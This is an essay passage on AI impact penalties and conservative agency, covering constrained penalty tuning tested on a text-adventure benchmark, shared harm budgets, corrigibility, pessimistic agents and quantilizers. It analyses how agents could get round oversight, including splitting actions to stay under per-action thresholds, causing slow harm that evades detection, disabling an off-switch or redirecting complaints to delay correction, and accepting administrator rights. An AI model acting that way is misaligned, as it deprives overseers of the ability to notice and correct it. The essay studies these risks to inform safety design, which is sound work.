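How strong the penalty must be depends on how much the overseers' scores for harmful actions differ from their scores for the baseline. Suppose no harmful action is worth more than 10 points above the baseline, and the scores differ by at least 5 points in total. A λ of 2 is then enough to rule out harm. If the overseers' scores can be wrong by up to 2 points in total for the action and another 2 for the baseline, the difference may be only 1, and λ may have to reach 10. If every overseer scores a harmful action the same as the baseline, its penalty is zero, and no λ will prevent it. Overman and Bayati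 exclude this case by assuming that every action other than the baseline has some penalty.

### Results in a text adventure

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games in which players can often gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers. Each overseer judged one aspect of an action, such as its honesty or the harm it might do. The table gives average results for one game, *Hero of Kendrickstone*, over ten runs of 100 steps.

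| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| CCO, target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| CCO, target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| CCO, target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At the 10% target, the penalty halved the rate of violations and lowered the reward by about 9%. At the 5% target, it lowered the reward by about 27%. The reported uncertainty on each reward is between 7 and 13 points, so the slightly higher reward at the 15% target than with no penalty is probably due to chance. In a separate experiment, weaker overseers also kept the rate of harm close to the chosen levels when a coding agent had instructions to sabotage its work.

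The game was an easier test than it may appear. It has no action that amounts to doing nothing, so the researchers used the available action with the fewest violations as the baseline. Other copies of Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations for every action, and the loss was the number of violations in the agent's choice beyond those in the baseline. The system had therefore already identified the least harmful action by its own count, and could have avoided every violation it was able to recognize by taking that action. The experiment tested whether CCO could hold the agent to a chosen compromise between reward and violations, but not whether the penalty would catch a harm that nobody had thought to count.

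### Average rates and rare disasters

The guarantee requires a baseline action that is safe in every situation, and the car on the highway in the earlier example had no such action. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a baseline can be difficult to find in some fields.

Someone or something must also observe the losses. Delays do limited damage, because if each loss is discovered within 50 steps, the bound allows at most 50 extra losses. Random errors in the observations average out over time, but consistent errors don't. If a judge misses half of all violations, the system will settle at an observed rate of 10% and a true rate of 20%. If an agent harms people in ways they cannot see, the observed loss could stay at zero while λ falls.

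A long harmless record always lowers λ, even if the danger remains. In the game, λ peaked at an average of 0.57 with the 10% target. From there, 57 steps without a violation would bring it to zero. In the basic formula, λ could also become negative, which would reward the agent for actions that the overseers score differently from the baseline. Designers can prevent this by setting a minimum value for λ, which doesn't weaken the guarantee.

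Turner's procedure stops relaxing the penalty when the agent becomes useful, but CCO continues until harm reaches the target rate. CCO is therefore a poor way to keep a margin against unknown harms, because when known harms are rare, it relaxes the penalty until the margin is gone. A minimum penalty well above zero would keep some of the margin, but the designers would again have to choose that minimum without a formula.

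The method is also unsuited to very rare catastrophes, as Overman and Bayati note, and they recommend combining it with checks on individual actions. A very low target doesn't solve the problem, because the allowance for early losses is the same at every target. With λ₀ at 0 in the numerical example, the bound permits 21 losses even if the target is zero. With λ₀ at 2 and a target of zero, there are no losses, but λ never falls and the agent always takes the baseline action. For values of λ₀ in between, a loss is the only sign that λ is too low, and that sign comes too late if the loss is an irreparable disaster.

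### A dial between safety and capability

Both methods let people set how strictly the penalty limits the agent. Stricter settings make the agent more cautious until it does nothing, and looser settings make it more productive until it pursues its proxy without restraint. Turner's design gives a prohibitive penalty to any action that the agent expects to increase its allowed impact. This stops the agent from loosening the setting itself, but it doesn't stop the company that owns the agent from doing so.

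*Towards a New Impact Measure* reports Abram Demski's point that gradually relaxing the penalty was "just asking to be abused by greedy (human) reasoning". Turner agreed, and saw no way to find the lowest workable and safe setting automatically without using information about human values. He still preferred an adjustable setting to a design without one, where nobody would know in advance how much impact the agent could have.

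In 2019 Turner listed competition among the reasons to be pessimistic about impact measures. Companies under pressure tend to cut safety measures that take extra computation, programming or training time, and relaxing the penalty slowly adds to training time. If people know how to build powerful AI but not how to give it the right goals, a single company that sets the penalty too low, or drops it, could cause a disaster for everyone. If ten companies each independently have a 95% chance of keeping the penalty at a safe setting, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will not.

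Good intentions may not be enough. Suppose a company that lowers λ takes 5 units of profit from its three rivals and causes 8 units of expected harm, which fall equally on all four companies. It gains 5 and bears 2, so it comes out 3 units ahead. If all four companies lower λ, the gains in profit cancel out, and each company bears 8 units of harm.

Liability would change the first calculation. A company that had to pay for all 8 units would lose 3 by lowering λ. But no company can pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets, so liability is weakest for the worst harms. A rule that applied to every company would change the second calculation, much as the legal safety factor for aircraft stops manufacturers from competing by making weaker wings. Regulators could hardly prescribe a value of λ, because the same value means something different in every system. They could more easily prescribe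 a target such as CCO's α, because a rate of violations means the same thing for two agents with different rewards, provided both companies count violations the same way. A company that wanted a more capable agent would then have to ask for a higher permitted rate of harm, which is harder to hide than changing a parameter. It might instead narrow the definition of a violation or choose a lenient judge, so an outside body would have to control those too.

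Before they start to relax the penalty, companies can also commit in writing to what the agent must be able to do to count as useful, and let people who don't profit from a more capable agent decide when to stop. This addresses Demski's point about greed more directly than any formula does, but a company can abandon its commitment when a rival moves ahead.

A company's incentive to weaken the penalty also depends on how much it would gain by doing so. In the text adventure, raising the target from 5% to 15% increased the reward by 16 points, while removing the penalty brought no further gain. A company using the 5% target would therefore have had a strong reason to raise it, but once at 15% it would have had almost no reason to remove the penalty. A better impact measure reduces this incentive because it penalizes useful work less. Near the spawners in SafeLife, where AUP did not lower the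 agents' reward, even a careless company would have had no reason to weaken the penalty.

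## Whether a penalty gives people time to correct the objective

An impact penalty might be worth having even if it only slows harm down. If harm grows slowly and little of it is permanent, people have longer to notice that the objective is wrong, and the system has done less damage by the time they correct the objective. This argument fails if slower harm also takes longer to notice, if many small changes add up to a large one, if the system can stop people from intervening, or if nobody uses the extra time.

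### When the true objective arrives late

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) models the argument mathematically. An agent starts out knowing only how likely various objectives are. At some later step t, a person tells it the true objective, which it then pursues as well as it can. Similarly, an Uber driver with no passenger doesn't know the next route yet, but can wait close to many likely customers.

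Turner and colleagues prove that the value of what the agent does before the correction is the sum of two parts:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^i\,\bar R(s_i)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{t+1}\,\text{POWER}(s_t)\right]$$

Here $\bar R$ is the reward averaged over the objectives that might be true, γ is the discount on later rewards, and $s_i$ is the state at step i. POWER($s_t$) is how well the agent could do from state $s_t$ if it knew the true objective, averaged over the same possible objectives. The first part rewards the agent for acting on its best guess, and the second rewards it for staying able to do something else.

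In an invented example, a workshop robot has 100 steps and a stock of sheet metal. If it cuts up all the metal at once for the most likely orders, it earns 1 point per step on average, and learning the true objective later doesn't help because no metal is left. If it keeps most of the metal whole, it earns 0.8 points per step until people correct its objective and 1.2 per step afterward. Without discounting, cutting everything earns 100 points, and keeping most of the metal earns more than that if the correction comes before step 50. A correction at step 10 gives a total of 116 points, while one at step 90 gives only 84.

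If the correction has the same probability p of arriving at each step, the agent's best course is to maximize

$$\bar R(s_i)-\frac{p}{1-p}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_R^*(s_i^{\varnothing})-V_R^*(s_i)\right]$$

with later steps discounted more heavily, to allow for the chance that the correction comes first. $V_R^*(s)$ is the most reward the agent could expect on objective R from state s, and $s_i^{\varnothing}$ is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. This is an impact penalty with a weight of p/(1 − p). The weight is 1 if the average wait for a correction is 2 steps, 0.1 if it is 11 steps and 0.01 if it is 101. As the chance of correction approaches zero, so does the weight. The methods in the previous section found λ by trial and error, whereas here it follows from how soon people are likely to correct the objective.

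The formula resembles AUP, but Turner and colleagues did not derive AUP from it. It gives the agent credit for gaining options, which AUP penalizes, and it compares the present with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. It also requires a list of possible objectives with their probabilities, which is hard to specify. Its first term is the average of the possible true objectives, so a designer's proxy can replace that term only if the proxy is about right on average. The proxy in the earlier power grid example was not, because it rewarded loosening safety thresholds.

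### The gridworld tests

Turner and colleagues then tested AUP in two of the gridworlds described earlier, one with a crate that the agent could push into a corner and one with a person it could bump into. They trained one agent on the reward alone and another with AUP, let each act for ten steps, and then assumed that its objective was corrected perfectly. They scored each agent by adding what it had earned on the true objective during those ten steps to the most it could earn afterwards. Neither agent knew the true objective.

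| AUP agent compared with the plain agent | Crate | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 1,000 random objectives on which it scored higher | 78% | 49% |
| Average advantage on random objectives | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Median advantage on random objectives | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Advantage if the objective is to reach the goal without the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| Advantage if the objective is the exact opposite | −2 | −20 |

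The last two rows are the most informative. Once an agent has pushed the crate into the corner, it cannot get the crate out. An agent that leaves the crate alone can still push it there later if people turn out to want that, so it loses only the reward it could have collected in the first ten steps. The random objectives give weaker support, because in the world with the person, the AUP agent did no better than the plain one on a typical objective. The researchers were unsure why the two worlds differed.

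A variant of AUP that penalized gains in ability and rewarded losses led to exactly the same behaviour, so these worlds are too simple to show which form of the penalty is best. The tests show that a penalty can keep options open. The argument also depends on someone noticing the error, which the tests don't cover because the correction came at step 10 whatever the agent did.

### Option value

Economists had studied the same trade-off in decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when development is irreversible and people may later learn how much the area is worth. Someone who accounts for that later learning should be more reluctant to develop, even if they don't dislike risk. The extra value of waiting is now called quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value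 of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

Suppose a dam is worth 10. The valley it would flood has a three in four chance of being worth 4 and a one in four chance of being worth 24, so on average it is worth 9. Someone who ignores the chance to learn builds the dam. But if a study can establish the valley's value first, people will build the dam in three cases out of four and keep the valley in the fourth, for an average of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 24 = 13.5. The quasi-option value is 3.5, and waiting is worthwhile if it costs less than that. Waiting is worth only 0.7 if the study has a 20% chance of settling the question, and nothing if there is no study.

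The last case is the economic counterpart of a correction probability of zero. However, Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need to change when people can develop part of an area instead of choosing between all and nothing. An AI system's impact is also usually a matter of degree, so the existence of an option value doesn't determine how much impact to allow.

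### Letting the penalty fade

If the reason for caution is that people may learn more, caution should decrease as they learn. Matthew Barnett's suggestion that a penalty should fade as evidence about the objective accumulates fits this reasoning. Suppose an irreversible plan is worth 10 if the agent's objective is right and −40 if it is wrong. People can find out which is true within a month, but waiting loses 1 in either case. If q is the probability that the objective is wrong, acting now is worth 10 − 50q on average, and waiting, then acting only if the objective is right, is worth 9 − 10q. The agent should act now only if q is below 2.5%. If nobody could ever find out, it should act whenever q is below 20%.

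The right threshold for q depends on how much harm the wrong objective would do. If the loss would be 400 instead of 40, q has to be below 0.25%. Enough evidence to trust a system with the laundry is therefore not enough to trust it with a company, and if λ fell at the same rate for every kind of action, it would fall too early for the dangerous ones.

In the delayed-objective model, the agent learns nothing about the true objective until the person reveals it, so its reason for caution disappears all at once rather than gradually. AUP's random auxiliary goals don't change with the evidence, so designers would have to lower λ themselves.

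They would also have to decide what counts as evidence. An agent that learns from people's ratings may become increasingly certain of an objective that merely leads to behaviour that impresses the raters. Overman and Bayati's method lowers λ after a run of steps without observed harm, but slow harm goes unobserved at first, so λ could fall before the harm appears. It would be better to relax the penalty after the agent passes a test in which the right objective and a plausible wrong one lead to visibly different behaviour.

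### Slower harm can take longer to notice

Suppose a system does 10 units of harm a week and people notice after 2 weeks, when the total is 20. A penalty reduces the harm to 4 units a week, but people now notice only after 6 weeks, when the total is 24, so the penalty has made the outcome worse. Cutting the weekly harm to 40% of its original level reduces the total only if detection takes less than 2.5 times as long (here, less than 5 weeks).

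How much longer it takes depends on how people find out. The table assumes that they notice the faster harm after 2 weeks in every case.

| How people notice | Weeks to notice 4 units a week | Total harm by then |
|---|---|---|
| An inspection on a fixed date | 2 | 8 |
| The accumulated damage reaches 20 units | 5 | 20 |
| The harm stands out from random weekly variation | 12.5 | 50 |

The last row follows from the fact that the random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of weeks, so an effect 2.5 times smaller takes 2.5², or 6.25, times as long to detect. If people have to spot a pattern in noisy data, a weaker harm can do more total damage before anyone is sure it exists.

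*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) gives a reason to expect this problem outside invented examples. An incident such as an unauthorized disclosure gives investigators a place to start, but accumulating harm may never produce one. For instance, an institution that repeatedly relies on similar AI recommendations may reinforce a bias across many decisions, none of which looks wrong by itself. The argument is based on how these harms arise, not on measurements of how long people take to notice them.

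The first row of the table suggests inspecting the system on fixed dates. If the inspections are sensitive enough to find small effects, a lower rate of harm means less harm. Slow harm is also easier to recover from. If people or nature can repair 3 units a week, the faster harm leaves 14 units of damage after 2 weeks, while the slower harm leaves 6 after 6 weeks. The penalty then helps even though detection takes three times as long, but it would not help if the harm were irreversible.

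### Small steps that add up

A penalty weight sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of impact, but it doesn't limit the total impact. If an action gains the agent 1 point and its penalty is 0.5, the agent will take it, along with a hundred more like it if they are available. Dividing a large change into small ones doesn't reduce the penalty, provided that the measure registers every change and adds them up. But it does let the agent evade a threshold on each action. If the agent must consult a person about any action with a measured impact above 5, it can take twenty actions with an impact of 4 without consulting anyone.

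*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) gives the example of an agent that makes three $90 purchases in a day. Each is within the limit for a single purchase, but together they exceed the daily limit. Checks on individual purchases can't detect this because they don't include the total.

The choice of baseline can also hide accumulating impact. The stepwise baseline treats the effects of the agent's earlier actions as part of the normal state of the world. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is still intact right after the action, and by the time it falls off the end and breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Their solution, like AUP's, runs a model of the world forward with and without the action, but it compares the two futures at every later step.

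The comparison gives less weight to later steps. With a discount of 1% per step, permanent damage counts at 98% of its full value if it begins after 2 steps, but at less than 1% if it begins after 500. Even this measure can therefore miss slow harm unless the designers choose a discount close to zero.

When a penalty measures each step separately, the agent can also use up a margin that others need. Suppose a lake can absorb ten barrels of waste and dies at the eleventh. If the penalty counts only the loss of the lake, all of it falls on the eleventh barrel, so the agent stops at ten, and one more barrel from anyone else kills the lake.

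In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated this problem with 50 purchasing agents. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, and their company was willing to risk $250,000 in unrecoverable losses. A price alert then gave all of them a reason to buy at once. Every order passed its own checks, but the group exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. The checks were sufficient with ten agents, but with 1,000, losses reached 48 times the limit.

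The researchers' alternative is a running budget that all the agents share. Software outside the agents' control charges each order an estimate of the loss it will cause, set high enough that the actual loss exceeds it only 5% of the time, and refuses any order that would take the total over the limit. This kept losses at about half the limit for groups of every size. However, only 14% of the orders prompted by the alert went through, and afterwards even routine orders had to wait until the budget refilled.

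A control that stopped all purchases once observed losses reached the limit did worse. The final loss was 1.03 times the limit when the software detected losses immediately, but 2.2 times the limit when it detected them 50 time steps late. A delay in detection therefore adds less to the loss if the system has to reserve part of a budget before it acts.

How often the budget refills also matters. When the shared budget refilled at the start of each period, someone who spread a harmful campaign over three periods still got 72% of it through. A single budget for the whole time either stopped the agents from working or made no difference. People could instead refill the budget only after reviewing what the agents had done with the last one, so that the total allowed would grow only as people learned its effects.

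If an agent carries its past impact penalties forward and counts them against any new plan that involves acting, a long series of small steps eventually stops being worthwhile. Without this running total, an agent that keeps failing at a task may go on trying indefinitely, because each new attempt is judged only on its own small penalty.

All budgets depend on the estimates behind them. *CASEL* (2026), a method for deciding when an agent may use a tool without further checks, includes an optional budget for the total estimated harm from unchecked actions. The paper proves that the expected harm from these actions stays within the budget if no estimate is below the true expected harm. Estimates that are right on average are not enough, because if half of them are too low, an agent that prefers actions with a small charge will mostly choose from that half. In the simulation by Mohammadi and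 Bindschaedler, setting the charges at half their proper level broke the limit in 32% of runs. When the price alert also reduced the share of losses that the company could recover from 75% to 25%, the limit was broken in 59% of runs while the budget still appeared to hold.

Unlike money, impact has no common unit. A budget for it would have to add up deleted files, polluted water and misled customers, and a mistake in comparing them would make the total meaningless. A budget is most convincing when designers can count the harm they are worried about, but an impact penalty is meant for harm they have not identified. The best use of a budget here may be to limit the total of whatever the penalty measures, although this second check would rely on the same imperfect number.

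### Whether people can still intervene

In the delayed-objective model, the agent can't change when the correction comes. Turner and colleagues point out that a real agent may prevent people from correcting it, to better pursue its present objective, or may move so far away that they can't easily reach it. An agent rewarded for its own future abilities could have a reason to do either.

An agent is *corrigible* if it accepts correction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an optimal agent resists being switched off whenever staying on is worth more to it. The agent in the delayed-objective model will accept a new objective because it is uncertain about its current one. An AUP agent has a fixed proxy objective and no such uncertainty, so only the penalty restrains it.

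Suppose an agent expects to earn 50 more points if nobody corrects its proxy. If disabling the off-switch has a measured impact of 25, the penalty weight λ must be above 2 to deter it. The penalty worked in roughly this way in the gridworld where an AUP agent with enough foresight left the off-switch alone. But if the agent can get the same result by redirecting people's complaints to an address that nobody reads, with a measured impact of 1, λ must be above 50. Delaying a correction may require much less visible change than preventing one by force.

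People can make it harder for the agent to block correction by keeping the tools for it out of the agent's reach, for instance by collecting complaints through a separate system. They can also have the agent's permission to act expire unless someone renews it. The agent then gains nothing by keeping people uninformed, though it may still gain by misleading them. Neither measure helps much if people come to depend on the system so heavily that they can't stop it without great harm, which is a serious possibility in the gradual disaster that Paul Christiano described.

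Turner and colleagues also note that they know how to write down the objective of an agent that keeps its options open, but not how to train an AI to reliably have that motive. If training produces a different motive, the written objective doesn't describe what the agent will do.

### Using the time

If a system does h units of harm a month and each monthly review has a probability p of leading to a correct repair, the expected harm before the repair is h/p. With 16 units a month and a 20% chance, that is 80 units. Either doubling the chance to 40% or halving the monthly harm would reduce it to 40. Without reviews or any other way of finding the error, the harm continues indefinitely at whatever rate the penalty allows.

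The delayed-objective model leads to the same conclusion more clearly. When the probability of correction is zero, the agent can't do better than maximize its best guess at the objective, and keeping options open has no value. A penalty could still be worth having for the damage it prevents directly, but a company can't also claim that it gives people time to correct the objective if nobody is assigned to do so.

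People need time to repair the objective as well as to find the error. In the model, the person tells the agent the complete and correct objective, but in practice the repair will be another proxy. If only half of all repairs are right, p is half of what the detection rate alone would imply. Waiting can also eliminate options. A system that delays distributing a vaccine during an epidemic can still choose another plan, but some people who needed the vaccine will die before they get it.

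Reviews therefore need people with the authority to change the objective, and enough of them to keep up. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation included a limited form of this, in which human approvers could authorize up to 50 extra orders per period. This allowed 93% of the activity that had stalled after the price alert to go ahead, and added $75,000 in risk that someone had knowingly accepted. If the approvers could have authorized unlimited orders, the agents could have used the approvers to get around the budget.

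## What it means for an AI system to act conservatively

An agent that keeps options open so that people can correct its objective later is conservative in one sense. Researchers and AI companies also call systems conservative or cautious when they change little, assume the worst, avoid gambles, behave as people ordinarily do, or ask before acting. A system can do any one of these without the others, and in some situations they require opposite actions.

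### Changing little and keeping options open

An AI system can act conservatively by keeping the world close to a baseline state, which Armstrong and Levinstein proposed to track with millions of scattered variables. Turner and colleagues use "conservative agency" to mean pursuing the given reward while preserving the ability to pursue other rewards. Repainting every room in a house is a large change, but it closes off almost no options because the owner can paint the rooms again. Deleting the only copy of an encryption key changes just a few bytes and can make a company's records permanently unreadable.

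### Assuming the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that plans for the worst case it considers plausible. The agent has a set of world-models, each of which predicts the agent's observations and rewards. It gives each model a probability and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. It then takes the most probable models until their probabilities add up to more than a chosen number β. It judges each plan by its lowest expected reward under any of those models, and follows the plan for which this is highest. Since the models can differ on which events bring reward, the worst case can include the worst plausible objective.

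Suppose three models have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 4%, and many others share the remaining 1%. A bold plan earns 0.9, 0.8 and 0 in the three models, and a cautious plan earns 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. With β at 0.9, the agent considers only the two most probable models and chooses the bold plan, which earns at least 0.8 in both. With β at 0.97, it also considers the 4% model and chooses the cautious plan.

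An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one guess about the mentor's behaviour from its beliefs. If the mentor's result in that world would beat the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance that it defers to the mentor falls to zero.

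They also prove that, for a suitable β, the agent will probably never be the one to cause an event that has not happened before, even if its designers cannot describe the event they fear. This is because one possible world-model matches the true one except that all reward stops if the event occurs. Until the event occurs, both models make the same predictions, so no evidence can change their relative probabilities. If the model in which reward stops starts out a hundredth as probable as the true one, it stays that way, and an agent with β a little above 0.99 goes on avoiding the event.

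Nobody can compute this agent's choices in a realistic setting, although Cohen and Hutter hope that approximations will keep some of its properties. The theorem also gives no protection once a harm has a precedent. In the earlier power grid example, if engineers had ever loosened the safety thresholds themselves, the agent could loosen them too. More pessimism is also not always better. Cohen and Hutter cite Gaskett's 2003 experiments, which found that always planning for the worst possible return did more harm than good.

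### Avoiding gambles

Designers can make an agent avoid uncertain results by subtracting a penalty for variance in its reward, or by making each extra unit of reward count for less than the last. For example, an agent that values rewards by their square roots prefers a certain reward of 100, which is worth 10 to it, to a 10% chance of 4,000, which is worth 6.3, even though the gamble averages 400. An author at Forethought, a research organization, notes that diminishing returns of this kind are compatible with maximizing expected utility.

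Neither method helps much when the system is confident in a wrong objective. If loosening the thresholds on the power grid is certain to earn a high proxy reward, the system takes no risk with that reward by doing it.

### Choosing among ordinary actions

Some researchers want systems that optimize less hard, an approach they call mild optimization. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed one form of it, the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a system that maximizes its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer would start from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the trades people make, rank them by expected profit, and pick at random from the top fraction q.

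If γ(a) is the probability of action a in the ordinary distribution, the quantilizer takes that action with a probability of at most γ(a)/q. For any cost c that is never negative, its expected cost therefore satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c]$$

If one ordinary trade in a million causes a crash, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% causes one at most once in 100,000 trades, even if its objective ignores crashes entirely. Designers don't have to measure the harm or even know what it is. Taylor also proved that if designers know only that ordinary actions do little harm on average, no other method gives a higher proxy reward with the same guarantee.

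This limit is firmer than the KL penalty on chatbots. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, the most overrated answer had a probability of one in a trillion in the base model and one in 100,000 after training with the KL penalty. A quantilizer with q at 1% would give that answer with a probability of at most one in ten billion.

The bound assumes that costs are never negative. Suppose half of all ordinary actions do 1,000 units of good and half do 1,000 units of harm, so the average cost is zero. If the proxy ranks the harmful half higher, a quantilizer with q at 50% does 1,000 units of harm every time.

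Repeated choices also weaken the bound. If a disaster requires five unusual trades in a row, each with a probability of 1%, ordinary traders cause it once in ten billion attempts. A quantilizer with q at 10% that chooses each trade separately could cause it as often as once in 100,000 attempts. Choosing among whole sequences of trades would keep the limit at one in a billion, but designers would then need to know how likely traders are to make each sequence.

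The Forethought piece describes training a quantilizer as an open problem. If designers already have a good model of ordinary behaviour, they can draw 100 actions from it and take the highest-scoring one. This method has the same cost bound as a quantilizer with q set to 1%.

### Asking before acting

An agent can also hand the decision to a person. Cohen and Hutter point out that someone who would never take a dangerous sequence of actions by accident may still fail to recognize it as dangerous. Asking a person to approve the agent's plan therefore protects less well than asking the person what to do.

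### Three cases

The table shows how each kind of caution would affect a surgical robot told to stop halfway, an agent that could release a successful vaccine, and an agent offered administrator rights it may not need. The penalties use the inaction baselines described earlier.

| Kind of caution | Robot told to stop | Vaccine | Administrator rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing little | lets go | withholds it | accepts |
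| Keeping options open, counting losses only | may ignore the order | may withhold it | accepts |
| Keeping options open, counting gains too (AUP) | lets go | depends on the auxiliary goals | declines, unless they come by default |
| Assuming the worst | hands over to the surgeon | leaves the first release to people | could do either |
| Penalizing variance | may let go | may withhold it | tends to accept |
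| Choosing ordinary actions | does what surgeons do | seldom produces one | does what employees do |
| Asking first | needs something safe to do meanwhile | waits for approval | asks whether it needs them |

Suppose a surgical robot is holding a torn artery closed when the surgeon orders it to stop. If its arms go limp, the patient bleeds to death. The surgeon wants it to stop operating but keep the artery closed until someone takes over.

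Suppose a surgical robot is holding a patient's artery closed when it is ordered to stop. If its impact penalty measures change from inaction, the robot is penalized for keeping the patient alive but not for letting go. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) has the same fault, because Turner and colleagues chose a baseline under which doing nothing is never penalized. That baseline is also what makes an AUP agent accept shutdown. If the penalty counts only losses, the robot can hold the artery without penalty, but it can also ignore the order and finish the operation.

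A variance penalty can produce an even stranger choice. Suppose letting go is certain to give an outcome worth 2, while holding on gives 10 nine times out of ten and 3 otherwise. Even the worst outcome of holding on is better than letting go, but holding on has a variance of 4.41. With a weight of 2 on variance, holding on scores 9.3 − 8.82 = 0.48 and letting go scores 2, so the robot lets go. An agent with diminishing returns would never make this mistake, because it always prefers a plan whose every outcome is better.

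A quantilizer would probably hold on if the ordinary actions it samples from are those of surgeons who were told to stop in the middle of an operation. If the actions come from surgery in general, most of them continue the operation.

When doing nothing would be unsafe, designers can specify a safe fallback for each stage of a task and measure impact relative to that fallback instead of inaction. A surgical robot would withdraw if the first incision hasn't been made, and otherwise keep hold of whatever it is holding and call the surgeon. But only people who understand surgery can write the list of fallbacks, and it covers only the stages they think of.

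The vaccine is meant to cause a large change. If impact is measured against a world in which the AI never acted, each survivor counts as impact for as long as they live. The AI could then reduce its penalty by collecting the reward for saving patients and letting them die afterward, just as it could put the vase back on the belt. A measure that counts lost options may also penalize ending the disease, because a world with the disease becomes harder to reach.

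Cohen and Hutter's theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would also leave the first eradication of a disease to its mentor. People may want an agent to defer in this way on a vaccine.

If one in 1,000 ordinary research plans leads to a working vaccine, a quantilizer with q at 1% picks such a plan at most 10% of the time. With q at 0.1%, it might succeed every time, but its expected harm could then be 1,000 times that of ordinary research.

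Accepting administrator rights may change only one line in a permissions file, so an agent penalized only for the size of its changes has almost no reason to decline them. A penalty on lost options doesn't discourage accepting either, because the agent gains options. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) also penalizes gains in the agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals. If the rights tripled what the agent could achieve on every auxiliary goal, the ratio of penalty to scale would be 2, and at the default weight of 0.67 the rights would have to be worth more than 1.34 points on the task for the agent to accept them. However, AUP measures change relative to doing nothing, so if the system grants the rights automatically unless the agent declines, AUP penalizes declining.

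Avoiding variance is a poor guide to acting conservatively because it can favor gaining control. An agent with more control can repair more of what goes wrong, which makes its results more predictable. Pessimism can also favor gaining control if the worst plausible case is an emergency in which the agent lacks the permissions it needs. A quantilizer based on employees' behavior copies their habits, and many employees accept any permission they are offered. Its bound on expected harm applies to each action, so an agent that acts 1,000 times as often as an employee can still do far more harm in a day.

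Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing an agent's empowerment, meaning its control over its future observations. This penalty addresses this case more directly, but the measure of empowerment depends too much on how designers encode the agent's actions, as Turner and colleagues point out.

Most people would want the robot to hold the artery, the vaccine to go ahead after trials, and the agent to decline rights it doesn't need. Asking a person first comes closest to producing all three outcomes, but it requires a safe fallback, enough time, and someone who understands the plan.

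### Research for the sake of clarity

Matthew Barnett listed clarifying such distinctions as the fourth use of impact research. He argued in 2019 that separating changes in the world from changes in what someone can achieve had already made discussion more exact. For instance, he thought that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which refers to humanity's potential, was about what people can achieve. He also compared the work to Manheim and Garrabrant's list of Goodhart mechanisms, which is useful although it solves none of them. But he conceded that there was no special reason to clarify impact before other ideas, and warned against defending a particular project on the grounds that research in general is valuable.

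Alexander Turner provisionally accepted the criticism that a low-impact system could not do very ambitious things, but he thought it missed the main reason he was interested in the subject. He hoped to define power mathematically and prove when agents with very different goals would all seek it. This work has had some success, as the POWER term in the delayed-objective model shows.

A participant in a 2019 online discussion of impact measures argued that dividing a problem helps only if its parts can be solved separately. On this view, a cost measure works only if designers specify both the goal and the cost correctly, because they must distinguish side effects from intended consequences, and good side effects from bad ones. The participant thought that a solution to alignment would probably include an impact measure, but that solving impact first would not bring that solution nearer. Another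 participant gave the example of a robot that leaves a vase intact, after which someone hits his head on it. Leaving the vase alone had little impact at the time but a large one later, so judging long-term impact already requires knowing what people value.

The participant who doubted that the problem could be divided still thought the research worthwhile. Relative reachability had shown how much a useful description of the world must reflect human concerns. It also suggested asking people how different two outcomes are, rather than which is better, and training a system on their answers.

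The three cases partly support both sides. The definitions alone show that an agent penalised for losses would accept administrator rights and that one penalised by AUP would let go of the artery, and a designer who asks for "conservative" behaviour needs to know this. But only human values make the patient's death a bad result, so a designer can't use the concept of conservatism to choose a measure. This justifies funding some of the research, but it doesn't give us reason to expect a deployed penalty to work.

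*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2022) bases caution on human norms from the start. Bajgar and Horenovsky would separate a system's goals from constraints based on negative rights, which protect people from interference, such as the right to life and the protection of property. The system would discard any plan that it predicted a court-like body would find in violation of these rights. A safe vaccine given with consent would pass however much it changed the world. The robot's case would depend on whether letting go of the artery counts as harming the patient or as failing to help, and a court would probably call it harm because the robot had already taken charge of the artery. Accepting administrator rights would also pass because it violates nobody's rights, so this approach would miss an agent that was merely accumulating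 power. Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest that systems could learn to make these predictions from the body's decisions, but they don't offer a technical method.

### How developers word caution

AI companies now publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave, and these contain several of the same ideas in ordinary language. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026.

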